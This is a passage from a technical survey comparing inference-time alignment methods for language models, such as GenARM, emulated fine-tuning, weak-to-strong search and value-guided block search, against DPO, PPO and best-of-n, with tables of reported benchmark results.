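*Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (Wu, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tested both decoders on grammatical error correction with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. PARGS scored 2.96, slightly below the unguided model's 3.02, and FaRMA scored 3.53. FaRMA's lead over the unguided model was statistically significant (p = 0.03), while its lead over PARGS narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). GPT-5 preferred FaRMA's corrections to the unguided model's 64% of the time and to those of PARGS 63% of the time. The study did not test best-of-n, DPO or PPO.

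## Small tuned models guiding larger ones, against DPO and best-of-16

FaRMA had to learn to score every next token in one pass, but an ordinary language model already outputs a number for each one. A small language model trained on human preferences can therefore guide a larger one without any retraining of the larger model. The best-known decoder of this kind is GenARM (Xu et al., ICLR 2025). It tied with DPO when the guide was as large as the base model, and it beat best-of-16 with base models up to ten times larger than the guide. Guidance did less well in experiments that used the same scorer for both guidance and reranking.

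### DPO on a small model, added at decoding time

DPO leaves a developer with two models, the tuned model t and the untuned model u that it started from. The log-ratio of their probabilities is DPO's implicit reward, and nothing restricts that reward to the model that learned it. Emulated fine-tuning (EFT) applies it to another base model p, usually a larger one:

q(z | text so far) ∝ p(z | text so far) × (t(z | text so far) / u(z | text so far))^λ

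If p is u and λ is 1, then u cancels and the decoder samples exactly from the DPO model. With a larger p, it approximates the result of tuning that larger model with DPO. All three models need the same vocabulary.

GenARM uses one small model a instead of two. Its training loss is

loss = −log σ(βᵣ log a(w | x) − βᵣ log a(l | x))

where w is the preferred answer, l the rejected one and βᵣ a constant. This is DPO's loss without the division by the untuned model's probabilities. As Xu and colleagues point out, the scorer is then not tied to a particular base model, and it costs one extra pass per token instead of two.

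Dropping the division can push the base model further toward words it already favors, even when people don't prefer them. Suppose the base model gives one word 80% and a synonym 20%, and people have no preference between them. If t and u also give 80% and 20%, their ratio is 1 for both words and EFT changes nothing. A GenARM scorer with the same probabilities would move the base model to 94% and 6%. A scorer that training had barely changed would square the base model's probabilities, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5.

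### GenARM and DPO at the same size

Xu and colleagues repeated the ARGS evaluation with 300 prompts and GPT-4 as the judge. They started from the ARGS base model, a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, and trained both the GenARM scorer and a DPO model on the same preference pairs for one epoch. The decoders ARGS, CARDS and Transfer-Q used Khanov and colleagues' reward model. CARDS accepts or rejects short segments, and Transfer-Q extends each of ten candidate tokens by 20 more tokens and scores the results.

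| Method | Wins against DPO | Ties | Losses | Ties count as half | Seconds per 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% | 26.9% | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% | 33.7% | 130.5 |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 87.1 |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | 51.4% | 7.3 |

Allowing for sampling error on 300 prompts, GenARM tied with DPO and the other three methods lost. In direct comparisons, GenARM scored 69.4% against ARGS, 69.2% against Transfer-Q and 57.3% against CARDS, with ties again counted as half a win. These results are close to what one would expect from the scores against DPO.

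The three losing methods all used a reward model trained on complete answers to score unfinished text, so the results support training a model specifically to score at the token level. Training one took about as long as training an ordinary reward model on the same data (12,162 seconds compared with 11,722).

For a 7-billion-parameter base model, though, a tie with DPO is a poor reason to use GenARM. DPO needed about the same amount of training, and its answers take half the computation because no second model runs beside it. Some of GenARM's score may also come from the sharpening effect, since its scorer started from the base model and Xu and colleagues used an exponent of 1. In the ARGS experiments, greedy decoding got a higher reward than nucleus sampling even without guidance. Sampling from the DPO model at a lower temperature would have tested whether sharpening contributed to GenARM's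 result.

### Guiding models of up to 70 billion parameters

The case for GenARM is stronger when the base model is too large to retrain. Xu and colleagues used Tülu 2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Its developers had released a DPO version of each, trained on UltraFeedback. Xu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter scorer on the same data and used it to guide all three base models. They measured win rates against the unguided 7B model on AlpacaEval 2, both raw and corrected for length.

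GenARM beat best-of-16 at every size. It also beat DPO at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B it recovered more than 70% of DPO's improvement without training the 70B model. Guiding the 70B model takes about 1.1 times the computation of running it unguided, while best-of-16 takes 17.6 times. Because GenARM's scorer needs only one pass, best-of-n with matched computation would have an n of 1.

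The size of the improvement depends on the opponent. When Xu and colleagues compared the same answers with GPT-4's, GenARM recovered a little over 60% of the 70B DPO gain on the length-controlled win rate and 50% on the raw one. Best-of-16 now beat both GenARM and the 70B DPO model on the length-controlled rate, though GenARM still beat best-of-16 on the raw rate. Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to length, because best-of-16 wrote much shorter answers than GPT-4 and the length correction raised its score to compensate. In direct comparisons with best-of-16, GenARM won on both rates at every size. The direct comparison is more relevant, but the length-controlled rate is not a very solid basis for ranking the methods, since changing the opponent can reverse their order.

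### How much the best-of-16 reward model explains

Best-of-16 ranked its answers with a different 7B model from the one that guided GenARM. Xu and colleagues trained both scorers from Tülu-2-7B on UltraFeedback for three epochs, so differences in data or size can't explain the result. But the scorers differed in learning rate and output layer, and Xu and colleagues don't report how accurately either one orders answers. They also didn't try ranking the 16 answers by GenARM's own total score, which would have shown whether the difference in scorers explains the result.

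Best-of-16 might have lost to GenARM even with an equally good reward model, because the two methods probably diverged from the base model by very different amounts. The KL divergence of best-of-16 is at most 1.84 for the whole answer, while GenARM's adds up token by token and has no such limit. Best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate possible at its own KL, so GenARM's lead probably reflects a larger divergence, a better scorer, or both. We can't tell how much each contributed without KL figures.

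*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same scorer to guide decoding with EFT and to rank complete answers in best-of-n. The scorer was the log-ratio between a 7B DPO model and its untuned version, and the paper tested two such public pairs, Zephyr and Tülu 2. The guided models were already tuned to follow instructions. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with the figure for the Zephyr pair first in each cell and the figure for the Tülu 2 pair second. EFT was impossible where the guided model's vocabulary differed from the pair's. The last column shows the paper's own method, which samples as many tokens as best-of-n.

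| Model guided | n | Unguided | EFT | Best-of-n | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 16 | 10.1 | 9.1 / 10.1 | 13.1 / 11.6 | 13.7 / 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 4 | 16.2 | 15.5 / 16.6 | 17.6 / 16.7 | 19.1 / 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16 | 22.9 | – | 25.4 / 22.4 | 27.2 / 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4 | 34.4 | – | 36.6 / 36.0 | 37.9 / 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 4 | 16.0 | – | 19.6 / 18.6 | 20.1 / 19.8 |

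When both methods used the same scorer, best-of-n did at least as well as token-by-token guidance in all four cases, but it used n times the computation. The Tülu pair gives the most informative result. Its DPO model was trained on UltraFeedback starting from Tülu-2-7B, like GenARM's scorer, but it did not change the length-controlled win rate of Llama-2-7B-chat.

The most likely reason is that Xu and colleagues guided models with no preference training, which had much more to gain than Llama-2-chat. GenARM's sharpening may also have helped. Either way, GenARM's advantage over best-of-16 does not extend to chat models that have already had preference training.

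### Searching with the log-ratio

Weak-to-strong search uses the small models to choose between pieces of text instead of changing token probabilities. At each step, the large model generates K continuations of L tokens for each of W unfinished answers, and the search keeps the best W of the resulting W × K texts. This is blockwise best-of-n when W = 1, and ordinary best-of-W when K = 1, since the search then discards nothing until the end.

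Ranking unfinished text needs an estimate of where the text is heading, and the log-ratio provides one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues show that if t is the exact optimum for u, then for unfinished text

β × (sum of log(t/u) over the tokens so far) = V⋆(text so far) − V⋆(prompt)

V⋆ is the exact value, net of the KL penalty. In the two-token example, the optimum q⋆ starts with A 45.6% of the time and the base model does so 50% of the time, so the log-ratio is −0.092 for A and 0.084 for B. The difference of about 0.177 equals the gap between the exact values of B (1) and A (0.823). A value function trained on average reward gets this gap wrong. However, a real DPO model only approximates the optimum, and V⋆ is calculated for a small model writing the rest of the text, which the large model might continue differently.

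Zhou, Liu and colleagues first tested the search with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as the guide. They trained it on preferences generated by a gold reward model for Reddit summaries, and used the same model to evaluate the results. The search chose among 16 continuations every five tokens, with W and K both set to 4.

| Model guided | Unguided reward | Best-of-16 | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|
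| GPT-2 Large | −1.70 | −0.76 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.87 | −0.22 | 0.63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 1.08 | 1.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.14 | 1.46 | 2.01 |

The search gained more than twice as much as best-of-16 did with the same scorer and number of sampled tokens. It nearly matched DPO applied directly to the large models. But choosing every five tokens also allows much more divergence than choosing once, as in Quamar and colleagues' comparison.

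On AlpacaEval 2, the search beat best-of-n in all ten comparisons, by 1.7 points on average. Most of the gaps are within sampling error, and the ten results share prompts and models, so the evidence is weaker than ten independent wins. The experiment had no DPO baseline because Zhou, Liu and colleagues could not reproduce the training of the public pairs on the larger models. Unlike EFT, the method needs only sampled text from the large model, so it also worked on GPT-3.5 through an API, with continuations of 100 tokens.

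### Token guidance and search combined

*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), from largely the same group, tested two scorers in both roles. One was the log-ratio of a tuned pair, and the other was a value function trained with the CD-FUDGE loss. The paper's method, Integrated Value Guidance (IVG), steers tokens with the log-ratio and ranks 30-token continuations with the value function. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with the Tülu pair. Best-of-n and search both used four samples.

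| Model guided | Unguided | EFT | Search, log-ratio | Best-of-4, value function | Search, value function | IVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.0 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.9 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.5 | 19.6 | 22.8 | 22.1 | 27.5 | 26.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 25.6 | 25.3 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 32.5 | 33.8 |

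They repeated the experiment with a second set of scorers. Across all eight combinations, EFT improved the win rate by an average of 0.1 points, best-of-4 by 2.7, search with the value function by 5.1 and IVG by 5.9. So most of IVG's gain comes from the search. Adding token guidance to the search made the result worse in three of the eight combinations.

The value function guided decoding poorly token by token. With the Tülu set, it lowered Mistral's score on a held-out reward model from 2.05 to −8.01. The same value function produced the best search results, which is consistent with Controlled Decoding, where value functions were better at choosing blocks than tokens.

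In the experiments with GPT-2 guides, token guidance seemed to be enough for writing positive film reviews but not for summaries. On the film reviews, it raised GPT-2 XL's reward from 1.67 to 4.47, almost as high as the 4.54 from search with the same log-ratio. On summaries, it raised the reward only from −0.89 to −0.60, while search reached 0.53. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends largely on single words, whereas a good summary depends on longer stretches of text. They also fine-tuned the GPT-2 models directly with DPO and found that IVG did better on both tasks, but did not fine-tune the larger models.

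Search was also faster than EFT in the timing test on Llama-2-70B-chat, although it does several times as many operations. It generates its four continuations in parallel and scores them only every 30 tokens, while EFT runs two extra models before every token.

### Alignment-Aware Decoding and an ideal best-of-n

A developer who has run DPO on a model can also use the log-ratio to push that same model further. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (AAD; Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) discards every token less than a tenth as probable as the DPO model's first choice, then picks the remaining token with the highest ratio of DPO probability to original probability. A λ of 0 gives the original model and a λ of 1 gives the DPO model, while AAD corresponds to a very large λ among the tokens it keeps. AAD largely gives up the restraint that the KL penalty imposes on DPO, and Berdoz and colleagues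 do not report KL divergence.

Berdoz and colleagues tested AAD, first posted in 2025, on six preference datasets. They trained the DPO model on a tenth of the training data and scored the answers with either a reward model trained on all of it or a public one. AAD runs two models per token, so it uses about as much computation as best-of-2 from the DPO model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AAD beat best-of-2 in 61% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the dataset.

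They also let best-of-n choose its answer with the evaluating reward model. This always picks the highest-scoring of the n answers, so a weak ranking model can't explain a loss to AAD. On the Skywork dataset, this ideal best-of-n caught up with AAD at n = 4, using about twice as much computation. On Argilla and Nectar, it was still behind at n = 50. AAD evidently produces answers that the DPO model would rarely produce by sampling.

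It is less certain that people prefer those answers, because the DPO model and the evaluating reward model learned from overlapping data and may share errors. In a human study with a 3-billion-parameter model, 40 raters made 502 comparisons. They preferred AAD to best-of-2 in 73.5% of cases but to greedy DPO in only 58.7%. With roughly 125 comparisons per baseline, the second figure is only about two standard errors above 50%. Greedy DPO is the stronger baseline, since the raters ranked best-of-2 below even greedy decoding from the model before DPO, apparently because random sampling hurt the answers more than choosing between two of them helped.

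Part of AAD's advantage came from weak DPO training, since the main experiments trained only low-rank adapters. With the 3B model on UltraFeedback, AAD's lead over greedy DPO fell from 1.53 points to 0.55 when Berdoz and colleagues trained all the weights. With full training, EFT also beat AAD in 65% to 70% of comparisons on the Anthropic data. AAD still helped two public OLMo 2 models that had full DPO training. GPT-4 Turbo preferred AAD to greedy DPO 71.5% of the time at 7B and 75.2% at 13B, but the paper reports no correction for length.

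AAD improved PPO models on Argilla and Nectar, but on Skywork it scored 3.02, compared with 7.22 for greedy decoding and 10.4 for best-of-2. A log-ratio between two models is a reliable reward only if the training method makes it one, as DPO is designed to do.

### Successors from 2026

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, criticise GenARM's training signal because one preference label covers a whole answer, so the scorer may credit words such as "and" that had nothing to do with the preference. They instead prompt the large model to behave well and then badly, and measure how much the probability of each token in the preference data changes. They reward only the tokens with a large change and train a small model on these rewards. They report that the resulting decoder beats earlier guided decoders and DPO.

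Shen and colleagues also argue that a large model guided in GenARM's way imitates its small guide, which would limit it to the guide's ability. This is a real risk under strong guidance, but at moderate strength the large model's own probabilities still determine the next token wherever the guide scores the options almost equally. Ranking with a log-ratio also seems to avoid the limit, since weak-to-strong search raised Llama-3-70B's win rate from 34.4% to 39.1% using a DPO model that won only 9.5% by itself.

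GenARM can also handle several preferences at once. When Xu and colleagues guided Alpaca-7B with their helpfulness and harmlessness scorers together, the results were about as good as those of PPO retrained for each weighting of the two preferences, and better than those of merged DPO models. But every added preference meant running another scorer at each token. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) replaces these scorers with a single model that takes the weighting as an input, and uses a 7B version to guide a 65B model. It omits the retrained baselines at that size because training them would have cost too much.

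*REAR* (2026) also uses a log-ratio as its reward, but uses it to rank complete or partial answers in best-of-n or tree search, instead of adjusting each token's probability.

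## Comparisons on tasks with checkable answers

A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, or run generated code against tests. Accuracy then doesn't depend on a reward model or a judge, and long answers or a polished style can't raise it. If a method raises the scorer's score without improving the answers, accuracy stays flat or falls, so the over-optimisation is immediately visible. The check is imperfect because faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right number.

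Checkable answers also allow majority voting, which samples several answers and returns the most common one without a scorer. A scorer is therefore worth the extra compute only if it beats majority voting over about the same number of samples. The main experiments use mathematics, science questions and puzzles, but not code.

### Best-of-n with weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples, far more than is usual, on base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, from MATH (harder competition problems) and from the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For each question, they generated about 20,000 answers, drew n of them at random 50 times, and ranked the answers in each draw with one of four public reward models.

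With OASST, the smallest reward model, accuracy on GSM8K first rose and then fell as n grew, while the reward model's score for the chosen answers kept rising. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy at n = 8,192, as a percentage of the base model's accuracy. Each cell lists best-of-n first, then InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative Huang and colleagues propose.

| Base model | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
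|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 / 4.2 | 22.5 / 25.4 | 58.3 / 57.3 | 63.7 / 53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 / 5.2 | 11.5 / 14.4 | 27.4 / 27.5 | 30.5 / 29.7 |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 / 0.9 | 4.1 / 5.6 | 12.1 / 12.0 | 13.1 / 12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 / 0.3 | 1.2 / 1.3 | 5.7 / 5.4 | 5.9 / 4.8 |

Across all three sets of questions, ranking 8,192 answers with OASST left accuracy below the base model's in nine of eleven combinations of model and task, although some of the drops on MMLU are within the noise. With the other three reward models, best-of-n stayed above the base model in all 33 combinations. Best-of-n therefore seems to do worse than the base model only when the reward model is weak. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of every answer to one GSM8K problem, and ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so best-of-n will always choose a correct answer on a problem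 like that if n is large enough.

InferenceTimePessimism limits how far it can raise any answer's probability above the base model's. It scores all n answers and finds the threshold τ at which the average of max(0, r − τ) equals β, where r is an answer's score and β is the setting that controls the method's strength. It then accepts answers that score above τ with probability proportional to r − τ and rejects the rest. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, then τ is 0.55 and the top answers become about 4.5 times as likely as under the base model. Drawing more answers doesn't change that factor. Best-of-8,192 makes the top answers up to 8,192 times as likely, so it can often return one of the few answers that the reward model badly overrates.

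With a suitable β, accuracy barely declined as n grew. But the table's comparison favors the method, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each combination and left n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well. With ArmoRM, the method's caution lowered accuracy, most clearly for Mistral-7B. InferenceTimePessimism is best seen as protection against a bad reward model or a poorly chosen n. It doesn't save computation, since it has to score all n answers to set the threshold.

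The theory may explain why tuned best-of-n does well when answers are either right or wrong. If 5% of the base model's answers are correct, ideal decoding would make each of them 20 times as likely. No correct answer needs a much larger boost than the others, so a moderate n is enough.

### Guiding single tokens

Zhou and colleagues' decoder, Q♯, changes the probability of each next token. Its exact rule differs from guidance by average reward, as an example with right-or-wrong rewards shows. If one token leads to a correct solution 90% of the time and another always does, guidance by average reward at β = 0.1, their setting, favours the better token by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The exact rule favours it by a factor of only 1.1, which is close to the ratio of the two success rates.

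On MATH-500, with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, guidance by average reward raised accuracy from 43.9% to 45.3% at a KL of 26.8, while Q♯ raised it to 46.7% at a KL of 8.7. With the older Llama 3 8B, guidance by average reward lowered accuracy from 25.4% to 24.9%, while Q♯ raised it to 27.1%.

Zhou and colleagues also used their 1-billion-parameter value function to score complete answers, so their results allow a comparison between guidance and reranking with the same scorer. The compute estimates in the table assume 20 candidates per token and a scorer an eighth the size of the base model. In a weighted vote, each answer counts in proportion to its score.

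| Method | Llama 3 8B on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500 | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 69.1% | 43.9% | 1 B |
| One guided answer | 78.4% | 46.7% | 3.5 B |
| Majority vote, 8 ordinary answers | 85.8% | 57.0% | 8 B |
| Best-of-8, ordinary answers | 85.9% | 54.0% | 9 B |
| Weighted vote, 8 ordinary answers | 88.5% | 59.2% | 9 B |
| Weighted vote, 8 guided answers | 89.2% | 60.6% | 28 B |

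Best-of-8 beat a single guided answer by more than 7 points of accuracy on both tasks, but it used 2.6 times as much computation. One guided answer takes as much computation as 3.1 ordinary samples. If accuracy rises in proportion to log n, best-of-3 would get about 78% on GSM8K, level with guidance, and about 49% on the harder MATH-500, slightly ahead of it. This rough interpolation probably underestimates best-of-3, because the gains from extra samples usually shrink as n grows.

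Plain voting, which doesn't use a value function, matched best-of-8 on GSM8K and beat it by 3 points on MATH-500. The value function was more useful for weighting votes than for picking a single answer. Guiding all eight answers before a weighted vote took three times the computation and added 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH-500. Sampling error could explain either gain.

Token guidance looks better when the base model is much larger than the value function. The same 1-billion-parameter value function raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on MATH-500 from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter one raised it to 64.1%. Guidance with the smaller value function adds about 29% to the base model's computation, so even best-of-2 would take more computation.

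Zhou and colleagues compared guidance with retraining on an artificial puzzle. The model receives a graph with several paths leading out from a centre and has to write the path that ends at a given node. GPT-2 models trained to predict the next token learned to choose a first step at random and then follow that path, a shortcut that works 20% of the time with five paths. Q♯ and guidance by average reward brought accuracy close to 100%. Training with REINFORCE (a simple reinforcement learning algorithm) or a variant of DPO never raised accuracy above the shortcut's, and standard DPO reduced it to zero on the larger graphs.

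The puzzle suits token guidance unusually well, because only one token is hard to choose and the value function has just a few options to compare. The experiment did not test best-of-n. With a perfect checker, best-of-10 would find the right path 89% of the time, even with random guesses among five paths.

### Searching over reasoning steps

Much of the early work on mathematics guided whole reasoning steps instead of tokens, using process reward models, which score a solution after each step. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that how much each way of using extra computation helped depended heavily on the problem's difficulty. Choosing the method for each prompt made the extra computation more than four times as efficient as best-of-n. This gain came from adapting the method, so it doesn't show that step-level search is four times as efficient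 as reranking. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra computation also let it beat a model 14 times larger when both used the same total computation.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that the best strategy also depends on the language model and the process reward model. A strategy that works well for one pair of models may therefore work poorly for another. With a strategy chosen to suit both models, a 1-billion-parameter language model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500.

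Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, tried to make step-level selection cheaper by letting a small model draft the steps. At each step the small model writes n candidates, and each candidate gets an adjusted score:

adjusted score = r + (1/λ) × log(p(step) / s(step))

Here r is the process reward model's score, and p and s are the step's probabilities under the large and small models. The decoder picks a candidate at random, strongly favoring high adjusted scores. If the chosen candidate's adjusted score is below 0.5, the decoder discards the drafts and generates n candidates with the large model instead. With λ = 20, a step with a reward of 0.8 fails if its probability under the large model is less than about 1/400 of its probability under the small model. This can reject correct steps that the large model would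 only have worded differently, and Geuter and colleagues show an example.

The method was tested on four sets of mathematics and science questions besides MATH-500. The table gives average accuracy with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The time per problem is the reported time per step multiplied by the number of steps.

| Method | n per step | Accuracy | Seconds per problem |
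|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, soft best-of-n | 4 | 56.6% | 9 |
| Small model, soft best-of-n | 16 | 58.5% | 26 |
| Guided speculative inference | 4 | 65.2% | 15 |
| Guided speculative inference | 16 | 66.9% | 33 |
| Large model, soft best-of-n | 4 | 68.9% | 21 |
| Large model, soft best-of-n | 16 | 69.4% | 45 |

With the same number of candidates, drafting with the small model cut the time by about a quarter and lost 2.5 to 3.7 points of accuracy. But the large model with four candidates was faster and more accurate than the new method with 16. With a single candidate per step, which is close to ordinary generation, the large model got 67.5%, slightly more than the new method's 67.2% with 256 candidates. Drafting would compare better with a smaller process reward model, since the 7-billion-parameter one took up much of the running time.

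Every best-of-n baseline in this experiment also selects step by step, so the results compare ways of generating candidate steps. They don't show whether selecting step by step beats reranking whole answers.

### Searching over long blocks

Steps are harder to define for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, note that a single response usually contains hundreds of line breaks, many of them in the middle of a thought. They selected among blocks of 4,096 tokens instead.

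To train the value function, the researchers cut solutions from four DeepSeek models at random points and had the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, finish each one. This produced 2.5 million solutions, which they labelled correct, incorrect or unfinished. The value function also has 1.5 billion parameters and predicts the probability that a solution will end correctly.

The search starts with N blocks and keeps the half with the highest values. It then writes two continuations of each one it kept, keeps the better continuation, and repeats until the answers are complete. A weighted vote among the finished answers decides the final answer. The average answer was about 11,000 tokens long, so the value function affected the search only two or three times per answer.

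The test set had 120 problems from four American mathematics competitions held in 2024 and 2025. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 19.4% of them with one answer per problem and 39.7% with a plain majority vote over 256 answers. The table shows how much different scorers added at the same budget of 256 answers.

| Scorer | Size | Weighted vote | Block search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
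| Value function | 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Ordinary (Bradley-Terry) reward model | 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd process reward model | 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math process reward model | 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Of the 26 points gained over a single answer, voting accounts for 20, weighting the votes for 3.5 and the search for 2.5, which is three problems out of 120. Accuracy also fell when Wang and colleagues picked blocks at random and kept everything else the same, which is further evidence that the value function helped during the search.

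The two process reward models, although larger, hardly improved on plain voting. Wang and colleagues suspect that the long, meandering answers of reasoning models are too different from the text the scorers were trained on. These long answers are the main change since the early experiments, which used models that wrote short solutions. A scorer that worked well in those experiments may not work with a reasoning model.

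Search did not help as much when the system returned the highest-valued answer instead of taking a weighted vote. Without search, best-of-n also did worse than a weighted vote at every budget. Singh and Chowdhury's experiment with stopping rules showed the same pattern. Best-of-n is therefore a weak baseline for questions with a single final answer, and a method that beats it may still lose to voting.

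Wang and colleagues also varied block length from 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 2024 AIME, one of the four competitions, and 4,096 worked best at each budget they tested. Accuracy fell as blocks got shorter, so the gains do not support token-level guidance. Wang and colleagues warn that an imperfect value function's errors could compound if a decoder used it at every token.

Some of the improvement may come from keeping answers short enough to finish. On some problem sets, up to half of the base model's answers hit the 16,384-token limit. The value function had learned to give low values to text that was likely to reach the limit. Answers from the search were 12% shorter on average.

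Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring takes well under 1% of the computation needed for generation. This is hard to reconcile with the usual count of operations, in which a value function as large as the language model doubles the total if it reads every token. Weighted voting needs about as much scoring as search, so comparing the two is fair. Plain voting needs no scoring, so it could use about 512 samples for the same number of operations, although reading text takes far less time than generating it.

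When the same value function was used with larger language models, search beat plain voting by 5.9 points at 7 billion parameters and by 1.4 points at 14 billion. On the 2025 AIME, one of the four competitions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 7.4 points lower with search than with voting. The value function was trained only on endings written by the smallest model, which may be why it helped the largest model less.

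Search also outperformed both kinds of voting after Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO, using correctness as the reward. But the benefit of PPO shrank as the number of samples grew. On two of the four competitions, the original model was more likely than the PPO model to produce at least one correct answer in 32 samples per problem. PPO may have made the answers less varied, which leaves a reranker fewer distinct attempts to choose from.

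## How results change with the task, the reward model and the research team

A method that does better in one comparison may do worse in another when the task, the reward model or the research team changes. The table lists the main comparisons so far. Guidance works token by token except in the two rows marked as block selection. "Level" means the difference was small or within sampling error, and a dash means the study did not report that comparison. Most studies did not give the methods equal compute.

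| Method | Task | Base model | Scorer | Against best-of-n | Against PPO | Against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Reddit replies | OPT-1.3b | Ordinary reward model | – | Won | Won |
| Controlled Decoding | Helpfulness | PaLM 2-XXS | Value function | Lost | Level | Level |
| Controlled Decoding (block selection) | Helpfulness | PaLM 2-XXS | Value function | Lost | Won | Won |
| VAS | Summaries | LLaMA 7B | Value function | Level (n = 128) | Won | – |
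| VAS | Dialogue | LLaMA-2 7B | Value function | Level (n = 128) | PPO unstable | Narrowly won |
| Iterative value function | Dialogue | Llama-3-8B | Value function | – | – | Level |
| PARGS | Summaries | GPT-2 Large | Partial-text reward model | Level (n = 10) | Level | Won |
| PARGS | Dialogue | Llama-2-7b | Partial-text reward model | Lost (n = 10) | – | Lost |
| PARGS | Varied instructions | Zephyr-7B | Partial-text reward model | Lost (n = 10) | – | Won |
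| FaRMA | Summaries, dialogue | Llama 1B, Pythia 2.8B | One-pass reward model | – | Level | Level |
| FaRMA | Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | One-pass reward model | – | – | Won |
| GenARM | Dialogue | LLaMA-7B | Autoregressive reward model | – | – | Level |
| GenARM | Varied instructions | Tülu 2, 7B to 70B | Autoregressive reward model | Won (n = 16) | – | Won at 7B, lost at 70B |
| EFT | Varied instructions | Llama-2-chat, 7B and 70B | Log-ratio of two 7B models | Lost or level (n = 4 or 16) | – | – |
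| Q♯ | Mathematics | Llama 3 and 3.1, 8B | Value function | Lost (n = 8) | – | – |
| Weak-to-strong search (block selection) | Varied instructions | Chat models, 7B to 70B | Log-ratio of two 7B models | Won (n = 4 or 16) | – | – |

Token-by-token guidance clearly beat best-of-n only once, when GenARM guided Tülu 2, and in that comparison best-of-16 used a different scorer to rank its answers. Results against DPO vary the most. PARGS beat DPO on two tasks and lost on the third, but in one of those wins the DPO model scored below its own base model. The experiments usually differ from one another in task, base model and scorer at once, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the different results.

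Methods also tend to do best in the paper that introduces them. ARGS beat DPO in its own paper but lost to it when Xu and colleagues re-ran ARGS. VAS narrowly beat DPO at first, then trailed online DPO when Liu, Li and colleagues tested both. PARGS matched PPO on summaries, but got only about half of PPO's gain when its designers retested it with other models. This can happen without bad faith, because designers know how to tune their own method and a later team has less reason to tune it as carefully.

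### Controlled Decoding with Qwen and Llama

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* re-runs Controlled Decoding on newer models and reports that the method worked with one base model and failed with another. The paper mainly studies how to change a reward before using it for guidance, which it treats as a Stackelberg game. The leader moves first, giving every answer a new reward between 0 and a limit B. The language model follows with the closed-form optimum q⋆ for that new reward. The leader chooses the new reward to maximize the average of the original one.

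The leader does best by giving a reward of B to every answer whose original reward is above a threshold m, and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold differs between prompts and equals the steered model's average original reward. Suppose the base model gives a politically slanted answer worth 1 point 90% of the time and a neutral answer worth 2 points 10% of the time. At β = 1, the original rewards raise the neutral answer's share to 23%. With B = 3, the slanted answer gets 0 and the neutral answer gets 3, which raises the neutral answer's share to 69%. The average original reward, and therefore the threshold, is then 1.69.

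In this example, the new rewards have the same effect as cutting β to a third, and the KL divergence rises from 0.07 to 1.00. In theory, no change to the reward can do better than the original q⋆ at the same KL, but real decoders only approximate q⋆, so shaping may still help them. The experiments used a smooth version of the threshold,

new reward = B × σ(α × (r − m)),

where α sets how sharp the step is. For Controlled Decoding, the researchers estimated m from ten sampled answers per prompt. They first tuned the guidance weight for the unshaped decoder, then used the same weight for the shaped one, which is fair to the unshaped baseline. The table gives average rewards according to the reward model that did the guiding.

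| | Unguided | Controlled Decoding | Controlled Decoding, shaped | ARGS | ARGS, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
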